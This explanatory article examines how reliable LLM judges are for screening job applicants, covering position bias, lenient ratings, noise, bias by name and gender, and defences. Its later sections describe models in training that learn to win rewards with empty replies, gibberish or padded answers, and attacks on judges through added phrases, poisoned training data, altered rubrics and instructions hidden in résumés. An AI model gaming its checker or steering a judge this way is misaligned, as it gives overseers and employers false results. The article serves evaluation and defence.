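Zarei and colleagues think that judges rely on position when they can't find much difference in quality. For example, suppose the favoured position adds 3 points to an applicant's score. If applicant A is 5 points better than B in quality, A leads by 5 + 3 = 8 in the favoured position and by 5 − 3 = 2 in the other, so A wins both times. If A is only 1 point better, A leads by 4 in the favoured position but trails by 2 in the other, so the verdict flips.

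Judging each pair in both orders therefore cancels a constant bonus for position and shows which verdicts could have depended on it. It's hard to save money by swapping only the pairs that look close, because the summaries in pairs whose verdict flipped were hardly more alike in wording or structure than the summaries in other pairs.

When the verdict flips, which could happen in half the pairs, the employer can treat the applicants as tied and have a person choose. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal" and had it reflect on each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%. The researchers had no human verdicts on which summary was better, so they measured only how consistent the judges were.

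For longer lists, the employer can repeat the ranking with the applicants in different random orders. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which this reduced position bias and substantially improved the rankings. Five applicants can be ordered in 120 ways, but five orders are enough to put each applicant in each position once.

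### Rating applicants alone or together

The hospital could avoid the problems caused by comparison by rating each applicant separately, but an LLM judge may then give few low ratings, as human managers often do. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested this with GPT-5 mini in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*.

The researchers first asked GPT-5 mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies on a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". About 60% got the middle rating, "meets expectations". They then asked which fifth of the group each executive belonged to. About 100 belong in the bottom fifth, but the model put only one there (0.2%). When it rated executives in groups of five, the ratings were more spread out, but it still put only 0.8% in the bottom fifth.

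Nobody can say for certain which chief executives are in the bottom fifth, so Rilke and Sliwka next used job applications written to planned levels of quality. They told GPT-5 mini to write short applications for three entry-level jobs, each matching a particular fifth of applicants in quality. A separate copy of the model then rated the applications without seeing those instructions.

Rating five applications together made the ratings less generous and more accurate. On the verbal scale, the average gap between the rating and the intended quality fell from about 0.75 points to 0.51. When the model sorted applications into fifths, the gap fell from 0.68 to 0.53, and about 20% of applications ended up in each fifth. Groups of three helped much less. The same model wrote and rated the applications, so both steps may have relied on the same picture of a bad application, and real applications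 could be harder to rate.

These results favour comparison, but the order in which applicants appear can affect their ratings. In a group of five, someone has to come last, and an applicant's rating may also depend on who else is in the group. The hospital could rate each applicant in several groups, in a different position each time, and average the results, but this would require several times as many ratings.

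Rilke and Sliwka's third test suggests another option. In an earlier experiment, workers had typed out the text in hard-to-read images, and human supervisors had estimated each worker's overall score after seeing only one page out of ten. The supervisors also knew that the average score was 42.5% and how widely scores varied. GPT-5 mini received the same information and rated the workers one at a time. Its ratings closely followed this formula:

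rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

A worker who got 30% on the page would receive a rating of about 36. That is sensible because one bad page could be bad luck, so the rating should lie between 30 and the average. GPT-5 mini's ratings were on average about 9 points closer to the true score than the supervisors'. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, the gap grew to almost 13 points because the supervisors became more generous and the model didn't.

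With this information, GPT-5 mini also sorted workers into fifths without being too generous, even though it rated them one at a time. So a judge may not need to compare applicants side by side if it is given a description of the whole group. The hospital could describe its usual range of applicants in the prompt and rate each nurse separately, which would avoid order effects. But a résumé is much harder to summarise than a percentage, and Rilke and Sliwka didn't test this with job applications.

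A judge's ratings of individual answers can also contradict its direct comparisons between them. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its pairwise choices in 23.32% of cases. One cause is that a five-point scale can give the same score to answers of different quality. If a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, it will probably output "4" for both, even though the weighted averages are 3.6 and 4.4.

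Wang and colleagues calculated this kind of average from the model's internal probabilities, using a finer scale. For pairs, they added up the probabilities from both orders instead of calling every flip a tie. Conflicts between scores and choices fell to 14.89%. Users can't see these probabilities in some commercial models, but averaging several scores gives a rough substitute.

### The same CV twice

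A judge may give a different answer when asked the same question again, even with the order unchanged. Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms with identical CVs. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for a legal officer's CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for a technologist's. Manatal was steadier, giving eight of ten identical technologist CVs a match of 28%.

Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a rule the group then set up in Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Applied to the earlier scores, this rule would have rejected two of the ten identical legal officers. The software also applied the rule inconsistently, rejecting two technologists who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

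Applicants also gave the same scripted answers in Talenteria's AI video interviews, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. Some of that variation may be because the AI interviewer asked different follow-up questions and sometimes repeated itself.

Talenteria (2026) replied that qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently. It added that the test used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation, and that the company has since switched to GPT-5 models and more specific scoring criteria. The current product may well be more consistent, but Talenteria gave no figures on this.

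Averaging works well against this kind of random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variation in scores was noise between runs. For GPT-4o mini, the intraclass correlation was about 0.58. If the noise is independent from run to run, averaging five runs would raise this to

(5 × 0.58) / (1 + 4 × 0.58) ≈ 0.87

Yes-or-no verdicts can be much steadier. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check AI-written performance reviews and career statements against a list of instructions. Some were objective, such as a 200-word limit, and others were subjective, such as a constructive tone. Each model answered every question 90 times, at the setting that makes output least random.

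Over 99% of repeated verdicts agreed for both kinds of instruction, with slightly more agreement on subjective ones. The reasons varied much more. For the 200-word limit, a judge gave its most common word count in about 19% of runs. It might count 185 words once and 192 the next time, but answer "yes" each time because both counts are under the limit. When the judge only had to find a particular phrase, its reasons were over 90% stable. For subjective instructions, the figure ranged from 35% to 83%.

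A judge can give different reasons in different runs without being wrong. It could cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another as evidence that a statement is action-oriented, and both could be good examples. But if it counts 185 words in one run and 192 in another for the same text, at least one count is wrong. Shergadwala, who works for the HR software company Workday, recommends using a program for anything a program can check.

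The study measured how steady the verdicts were but didn't check whether they were right. Yes-or-no answers also hide small changes that scores would show. For example, with a cut-off of 5, all ten of Talenteria's scores for the legal officer would have become "yes".

### Replacing the judge

Talenteria says it releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a different AI model. An employer might expect a newer or larger model to be a better judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive versions of MiniMax's M2.

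Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models on three sets of paired answers, only two showed a clear improvement. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model matched the human choice slightly less often than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%), despite being about 19 times its size. Better judges tended to have less position bias. On another dataset, reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest model's verdicts, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models.

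A replacement model can also be stricter or more lenient than the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared 12 judges on 977 Brazilian school essays, marked out of 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points, although all 12 agreed with human rankings of the essays about equally well. In one case, replacing a model with its successor shifted the average score by 133 points. A school that didn't know about the replacement could have mistaken this for a large change in its students' writing ability.

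### Repairing the scores

Local calibration can correct this kind of shift. The hospital's managers and the judge would score the same 30 to 100 old applications. If the judge's average is 12 points higher than the managers', the hospital can subtract 12 from the judge's later scores. In the essay study, this kind of correction reduced the worst rate of wrongly failed essays from 56% to 10%. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each model change was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

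Calibration corrects the judge's average score but doesn't show which applicants it has misjudged. If the judge overrates half the applicants by 10 points and underrates the other half by 10, its average is already right, so calibration leaves every error in place. Calibration also uses the managers' scores as the standard, so if the managers are too strict, the calibrated scores will be too.

Repeating the question doesn't help much with misreadings either, because a model tends to make the same mistake each time. If five judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues ran the same Qwen3 model repeatedly, the correlation between its errors was 0.94 to 0.97. Five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different models also helped less than it would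 have if their errors had been independent.

Suppose a model screening résumés for a hospital treats every nurse who mentions a ward as having intensive care experience. Swapping the order, averaging and calibration won't correct that mistake, and a second model may make it too. The hospital is more likely to find it by removing the intensive care experience from a few old résumés and checking whether the verdict changes.

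## Names, gender and writing style

A hospital can check its screener for bias by copying a nurse's résumé and changing only the name. Both versions list the same licence and four years in intensive care, so they should get the same score. If résumés with one kind of name score higher across hundreds of such pairs, the name is almost certainly the reason.

Bertrand and Mullainathan made the matched-résumé test famous with *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Résumés with White-sounding names drew about 50% more calls from American employers than similar résumés with Black-sounding names.

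A single pair of résumés proves little, because a judge can score the same résumé differently the next time. A name can also carry unintended signals, such as the applicant's age or social class, so a score gap between "Emily" and "Lakisha" may not be due to race alone.

### Studies that disagree

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used LLMs to rank résumés by how closely they matched a job description, much as a search engine ranks results. The models favoured White-associated names. A Brookings article on the study, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, adds that Black men fared especially badly.

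Later studies of other models found different patterns. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues, in which five models scored about 361,000 résumés. The models favoured women but marked down Black men with the same qualifications. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, models comparing CVs favoured women in every occupation, though the result for carpenters was less clear. Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones.

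Castleman and colleagues compared equally qualified Black and White men and women. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often, though GPT-5 came close to treating all four groups equally. Vohra and Ravikiran found no preference in their models when only the name on an application changed.

Castleman and colleagues suggest that training chatbots to avoid discrimination may have overcorrected in favour of Black and female applicants. They tested only finished models, so they couldn't compare a model before and after such training. Overcorrection also doesn't explain why the models An and colleagues tested favoured women but penalised Black men.

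### Ties and forced choices

The studies also differ in what they let the judge answer, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, each with a man and a woman who are equally qualified. It calls 90 pairs a tie, picks the woman in 7 and picks the man in 3. The hospital then removes the option of a tie:

| How the judge settles the 90 ties | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
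|---|---|---|
| At random | 52 | 48 |
| Two-thirds for the woman | 67 | 33 |
| Always for the woman | 97 | 3 |

The same judge could therefore look almost neutral or extremely biased, depending on how it breaks ties. Real decisions sometimes force a choice too. An employer who wants exactly ten names on a shortlist has to break ties somehow, and a consistent lean towards one group would then affect who gets an interview.

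Some of the gap in Castleman and colleagues' study remained when the models could abstain. With résumés that stated race and gender explicitly, the models chose a White man over an equally qualified applicant in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When one applicant was better qualified, the models wrongly chose applicants from each group about equally often.

Models generally abstained less often when a résumé signaled race or gender through an award, such as an "Emerging Leader Award" from a national association of professionals from a particular group, than through a name. If the White men's awards followed the same template, they would have come from an association of White or male professionals. A model might treat such an award as unusual or associate it with a political view, so the result may not reflect a preference about race or gender alone.

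The gaps between groups also depended on the job. They were smaller or reversed for a sales post that required German.

### How opposite gaps cancel

*Automating inequality?*, a November 2026 study in *PNAS*, looked at 98 American occupations separately. Researchers had six LLMs, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write 35,280 résumés, 60 per occupation for each model. They randomly varied the applicant's gender in the instructions. The models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries.

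Across all the occupations, the average difference between women's and men's scores was close to zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold over 80%, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, an article on a Russian technology news site.

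A simple example with invented scores shows how these gaps can disappear:

| Occupation | Women's average | Men's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 73 | 75 | −2 |
| Nurses | 75 | 73 | +2 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 74 | 74 | 0 |

A woman who applies to be an electrician still scores two points lower than a man, and the advantage for women in nursing doesn't help her. The average also depends on which jobs the researchers include. If they test three occupations like electrician for every one like nurse, women average (3 × 73 + 75) / 4 = 73.5 and men 74.5, so the model looks biased against women. Reversing the proportions would make it look biased against men.

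Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other (SMC España, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades*, 2026). It can explain only some of the disagreement, because *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* reports a preference for women in both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

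Results may also change from one generation of models to the next. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), which appears to describe an earlier stage of the *PNAS* project, reported that the models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The average gap is now close to zero, which may be because the models are newer or because the researchers changed the design.

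A test of a screener therefore needs separate results for each kind of job, for race as well as gender. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues) used data from a real hiring tool and found racial disparities in individual positions that disappeared when the positions were pooled.

### Small gaps near a cut-off

A systematic penalty of 2.7% lowers women's chances as a group, though for one applicant it may matter less than luck. On a score of 6 out of 10 it is about 0.16 points, much less than the variation in Talenteria's scores for identical CVs. That variation is random, so it helps some women and hurts others.

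A small gap in average scores can also produce a larger gap in pass rates. Suppose men average 75 and women 73, both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 80. About 31% of the men and 24% of the women would get an interview, a gap of about seven percentage points.

The *PNAS* researchers simulated this step too. In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. The simulation didn't involve real employers, so it doesn't show how many women have lost interviews this way.

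When the models knew the applicant's gender, they suggested salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. A woman who asks an LLM what salary to request could therefore ask for too little, unaware that the model would have suggested more to a man.

The salary results also depended on how the researchers indicated gender. When they used names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

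### Why removing the name may not be enough

The *PNAS* researchers distinguished two ways gender affected the scores. First, some models gave the same résumé a different score when only the stated gender changed. An employer could prevent this by removing the applicant's name and gender from the résumé before the judge sees it.

Second, the models wrote different résumés for men and women. Women's résumés more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. These differences in wording also affected the scores.

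Removing the name doesn't remove this second effect. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a program to guess the intended gender from the remaining text. It was right 81% of the time. But the models knew the applicant's gender when they wrote these résumés. A résumé written by a person, or by a model that didn't know the applicant's gender, might give fewer clues.

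Giving the models detailed information about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés for men and women more alike, probably because the models had less to invent. It didn't remove the bias in scoring.

According to Carrasco Farré, telling a model to be gender-neutral hardly helped, but telling it to favour women raised their scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation. That increase is over seven times the original 2.7% penalty. He adds that many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias. An employer should repeat the matched-résumé test after changing the prompt, since a well-meant instruction may do nothing or create a larger bias in the other direction.

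### Caste, and effects on individuals

In India, a surname can suggest an applicant's caste. Roy and colleagues tested four open-weight models with surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes, and with names associated with different races and ethnicities. They found little or no bias in any of the models.

Earlier results on caste are mixed. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. They also cite another from that year, by Rao and colleagues, that found no significant effect from changing the names in Indian interview transcripts. Models may respond differently to résumés and transcripts, so an employer can't assume that a result for one holds for the other.

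A surname can change individual scores even when its true average effect is zero. Suppose a hospital changes the surname on 100 résumés. Ten scores rise by 5 points, ten fall by 5, and the other 80 stay the same. The average change is zero, but the surname has changed the scores of 20 applicants.

Before blaming the surname, the hospital would need to score the same résumés twice without changing anything. If 20 scores still move by 5 points, the judge is unreliable, but there is no sign that it reacts to surnames. If the scores hardly move, the surname probably caused the earlier changes, and the hospital should look for what the affected résumés have in common. For example, the ten that lost points might all be for the same kind of job.

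### Writing style as an irrelevant signal

Two applicants with the same qualifications can also describe them differently. One nurse writes "worked in ICU four years, trained new staff". Another gives the same facts to a chatbot and gets "Dedicated critical care professional with four years of progressive ICU experience and a proven record of mentoring new colleagues". If the hospital is assessing nursing experience, both should get the same score.

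In its investigation of two recruitment platforms, Privacy International found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI-written CVs left out obvious information. Extra qualifications are therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores. The AI-written CVs may have scored higher because of their style, or because they repeated more of the job advertisement's wording.

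The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026) also reports signs of such a preference. A screener could prefer AI-written text in general or only text from the same model. In the second case, an applicant could gain an advantage by using the same chatbot as the employer.

The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study were more lenient towards their own wrong answers, but this may be because they repeated the same mistake when judging, rather than because of a preference for their own style.

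Castleman and colleagues used two models to write the résumés, partly because an LLM judge might favour its own output. Neither model was consistently better at picking the stronger applicant from résumés it had written, and Claude Sonnet 4 was a little less accurate with its own. A model could still favour its own text, because if it raised its scores for both résumés in a pair equally, it would still choose the same one.

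### How to test for a preference

To test for a preference, a researcher could have two models rewrite the same résumé, check that neither has added or dropped a fact, and have both models score both versions. Suppose these are the average scores:

| Judge | Version written by model A | Version written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 74 |
| Model B | 77 | 75 |

Both judges prefer A's version, so A may simply write better résumés. But its lead is 6 points when A is the judge and only 2 when B is. Let q be the true difference in quality, a the bonus that A gives its own text, and b the bonus that B gives its own. Then

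q + a = 6 and q − b = 2, so a + b = 4

The two bonuses add up to 4 points, though these scores don't show how much comes from each judge. They also can't show whether both judges favour AI-written text in general, because there is no human-written version. Adding one would help, but the researcher would also need people to rate how clear each version is. Otherwise, the AI versions might score higher only because they are easier to read.

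A test of whether judges prefer a chatbot's writing style must check that the chatbot's rewrite keeps the original facts. A chatbot asked to improve "trained new staff" may write "led the ward's training programme", which is a different job. A judge that scored the second version higher would be responding sensibly to a false claim, so the score wouldn't show that it prefers the style.

### When good writing should count

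An employer might reply that clear writing is a qualification. A ward manager writes incident reports and handover notes, and a confusing note can harm a patient, so it would be wrong to call a judge biased for rewarding clear writing in applicants for that job. The same preference is harder to defend for a theatre porter, who moves patients to and from surgery and writes very little.

Even for the ward manager, a polished résumé is weak evidence now that a chatbot can write it. Two applicants may write equally well, but only one used a chatbot. That applicant may speak excellent English but rarely write it, and may have sensibly used the chatbot to correct their grammar. The judge can't tell from the finished text whether an applicant used a chatbot, or why.

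The hospital could instead have a program or an LLM copy the relevant facts from each résumé into a standard form (licence, years in intensive care, courses completed) and show the judge only the form. This would hide the name and most of the style, but not clues such as a degree from a women's college. The extraction step could also miss facts that an applicant worded unusually, so someone should compare a sample of the forms with the original résumés.

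For jobs that involve writing, the hospital could ask shortlisted applicants to write a handover note on site, without a chatbot, and mark the notes separately with the names removed.

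## Answers that win credit without being right

Some LLM judges accept a single punctuation mark as a correct answer, even when they have the answer key. Suppose an applicant gives that reply to a question on the hospital's drug-calculation test, where the correct answer is 12.5 ml an hour. The reply should be easy to reject because it contains no number.

### Replies with no answer in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this problem by accident. They were training a small model to answer questions, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge comparing each answer with a reference. During training, the model's answers shrank to a few words. When the researchers gave it 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only the same stock phrase, the kind people write before starting a solution. The judge marked about 90% of the model's replies correct.

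The researchers then tried ten empty replies on ten existing judges. Four contained only punctuation or a blank space, and six were stock openings in several languages. The judges had the reference answer each time, so every acceptance was a false positive. These are the average percentages of empty replies that seven of the judges accepted, with the highest rate for any one reply in the last column:

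| Judge | Factual questions | Open-ended reasoning | Primary-school maths | Secondary-school maths | Competition maths | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
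| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |

A normal accuracy test wouldn't have revealed this, because ordinary answers are hardly ever empty. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.88. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to grade answers, also did very badly in its worst case.

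Oddly, Qwen2.5 72B did much worse than the smaller Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model sometimes solves the question itself, finds that its solution matches the answer key, and reports a match without properly comparing the reply. Hiding the question from the judge cut Qwen2.5 72B's false positive rate on primary-school maths from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. The rate fell only to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

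Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority verdict of five runs cut Qwen2.5 72B's false positive rate on factual questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate on primary-school maths from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Training a judge to reject them

Zhao and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a worked solution. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just introduces the problem, and labelled it as an incorrect answer. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples, none of which contained the ten test replies.

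The smaller of the two new judges accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its kappa with human graders was 0.90, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. The other team's judge, trained from the same model without the extra examples, accepted 1.1% on average. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where the other team's judge accepted 11.5%.

Some newer judges still have the problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's 2026 models on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6 35B accepted one single-symbol reply on 84.7% of the problems, although it rejected almost all the other kinds. It wasn't shown the questions, so hiding them from a judge doesn't guarantee that it will reject such replies. Qwen3.8 27B accepted each reply on at most 1.5% of the problems. Both are fairly small open-weight models, and the strongest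 current judges may do better.

### When the verdict is also the reward

An exam candidate would have to guess that an empty reply might work. A model in training can find out by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a judge rewards the ones it accepts, and the training makes similar answers more likely. If the judge accepts every right answer, then

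chance of reward = chance of a right answer + chance of a wrong answer that the judge accepts

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the training objective depends only on this total. Suppose a model can solve 15% of a set of hard problems, and the judge accepts a certain empty reply 60% of the time. Attempting the problems earns an average reward of about 0.15 and the empty reply earns 0.60, so training favours the empty reply over learning to solve the other 85%.

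In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model learned this kind of shortcut while training on maths. A program checked each answer first, and an LLM judge rechecked the ones the program rejected. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward rose sharply, while the same model's scores from a separate grader, GPT-4o, fell. The model had learned to answer with single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.

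The researchers had fine-tuned that judge, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. When they used the version they hadn't fine-tuned, the model being trained didn't find the shortcut, and it averaged 57.3 on maths tests, compared with 55.0 when only the program gave rewards. Sending a program's rejections to an LLM judge can therefore help, but a model can still earn rewards for wrong answers if it learns to fool the judge.

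A judge that gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning also stayed reliable throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning creates more opportunities for a misleading reply to influence the judge.

### Which weakness a model finds first

A high false-positive rate isn't enough for a model to exploit a judge, because the model also has to stumble on the right kind of reply. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure. In one of their runs, the model wrote 256 replies per round. It produced one kind of empty claim in 2.13% of replies, and the judge accepted that kind 61% of the time. It produced another kind in only 0.59% of replies, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The expected numbers of rewarded replies per round were

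256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

and the model exploited the first kind first. Of the 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation, and exposure picked out the first weakness in all 12. The judge's false-positive rate alone picked it out in six.

All 12 were on hard problems. The training method compares each reply with others to the same question, so an accepted trick has the largest advantage when nearly every honest attempt has failed.

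Lyu and colleagues had to add these replies to the model's earlier training because it wrote them by itself only 19 times in 174,760 replies. In three runs without the added replies, the model exploited nothing in 300 rounds. That is reassuring for short training runs with small models, but the larger models in the other two studies found their shortcuts without any such additions.

*Gaia2* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated code until the judge gave it credit by mistake. Adding a check on the style of the actions stopped this behavior.

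### Generous checkers and random mistakes

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can calculate exactly how good each answer is. A model had to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request by naming the facts that decided it. When trained with one flawed checker, which tested only whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision, the model learned to name almost everything, in one case eight facts when three mattered. Its score from the flawed checker reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact checker instead raised the true score to 0.871.

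A nurse who is asked why a dose is unsafe could list every detail on the patient's chart. The list would contain the real reason, so a checker that looked only for that reason would give the answer full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues could detect the risk before training by giving the flawed checker pairs of explanations of known quality. It preferred the worse explanation about 21% of the time. An LLM judge did no harm in the same experiment, so using one for rewards isn't always harmful.

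*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) goes further and argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate random mistakes from predictable ones. A model can learn to exploit a judge that accepts one particular empty reply, but not one that wrongly accepts one answer in ten at random. An overall error rate doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes.

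### Single scores and pairwise choices

Researchers knew before 2025 that added text could raise a judge's scores. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, used a small model to search for short phrases that would raise the score of any text when added to the end. Adding four words raised the small model's average score for the overall quality of news summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and for chatbot replies from 2.93 to 4.63.

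Pairwise grading was much harder to influence. The chance of beating another summary on overall quality rose only from 50% to 51.3%, and the largest gain in the four tests was to 57.1%.

This is probably because a phrase in single grading only needs to trigger a high score, whatever text comes before it. In a comparison, it has to make the text look better than a rival that changes each time. Raina and colleagues also ran every comparison in both orders, so a phrase that only pushed the judge towards the first text gave no advantage.

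Phrases found using the small model also raised scores from larger ones, including GPT-3.5, though less consistently for summaries. Keeping the choice of judge secret therefore gives an employer only partial protection.

Looking for unnatural wording was a weak defence. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of altered texts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. Half the test texts were altered, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67.

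Comparing answers doesn't protect against every attack either. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies. In one of them, by Shi and colleagues (2024), text tailored to the task made judges choose the attacker's answer from a set of candidates 89% to 99% of the time. The detection methods tested there missed at least 70% of the attacks.

### Tampering with the judge or its instructions

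The review also covers attacks that target the judge instead of the answers. In one study, altering 1% of a judge's training examples tripled the attacker's scores. An employer that downloads a judge from an unknown source cannot easily rule out such tampering.

Someone who can edit the marking criteria can skew a judge's verdicts without access to the model. In another study, small changes to a rubric cut a judge's accuracy on questions of harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while its results on the usual benchmark stayed good. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals. A hospital should therefore record who changes its criteria and, after each change, rerun the judge on old cases of the kind it actually handles.

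Better prompts can help, since the choice of prompt template changed judges' resistance by up to 40 percentage points. But Al Masoud and colleagues report that no single defence adequately protected against prompt injection, which is text placed in the material being judged to steer the judge. Job applicants can also try to steer a judge this way.

### Four checkers compared

How exposed a checker is depends largely on what a manipulator has to change:

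| Checker | What a manipulator must change | How an evaluator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The final answer, or some behaviour the program doesn't test | Run extra tests that the manipulator hasn't seen |
| LLM judge with an answer key | The wording around a wrong or missing answer | Have a program look for an answer, and slip in empty replies |
| LLM judge without a key | The argument, so that a wrong answer looks right | Have an expert solve a sample, and slip in plausible wrong answers |
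| LLM judge of quality | Length, tone or style | Compare scores with those of people and other judges |

A program that checks answers is least likely to accept a wrong one when the answer is a number. In Huang and colleagues' tests, over 99% of the maths answers that programs accepted were right. Programs are more likely to accept incorrect computer code, because their tests may not cover every mistake. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rajan in which the tests for 28.5% of the tasks in a well-known programming benchmark accepted an incorrect solution.

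With an answer key, a strong current judge can be very accurate on ordinary answers. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the correct verdicts at a kappa of 0.98 and accepted 0.1% of wrong answers. Those answers weren't written to deceive the judge, so an evaluator should also test it on some empty answers.

Without the answer key, the judge's kappa fell to 0.56. A judge without a key is also easier to manipulate, because it has no fixed answer to check a persuasive argument against. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees in a role-playing game, with players describing their actions in persuasive language. GPT-5.5 ruled wrongly 7.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 3.1% of the time. Newer models weren't always harder to sway, since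 GPT-5.4 ruled wrongly more often than GPT-5 (18.2% against 14.3%).

Manipulation is hardest to prove when the judge scores quality, because an answer can be longer or more flattering without saying anything false. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists wordiness and flattery as the main ways to exploit LLM judges in training. The best warning sign is that the judge's score keeps rising while an independent measure doesn't.

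*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a case in a model trained on medical questions. When GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards, the model improved on a separate health benchmark for 200 rounds, then lost a quarter of its gain by round 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the model was still improving at the end of training.

A second judge can provide that outside measure, but it can also be wrong. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, three leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, checked health answers against 454 criteria, and all three agreed on only 81.5%. For a quality such as "strong communicator", the hospital would do better to have its managers score a random sample of the letters without seeing the judge's scores, and to look first at the letters that the judge scored highly and the managers did not.

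## Hidden text in résumés and the defences against it

An LLM judge that screens a nurse's application receives both the hospital's instructions and the nurse's résumé as text. If the résumé contained a sentence telling the reader to shortlist the nurse, a manager would know that the nurse wrote it and ignore it, but an LLM may follow it because it can't reliably distinguish the employer's words from the applicant's.

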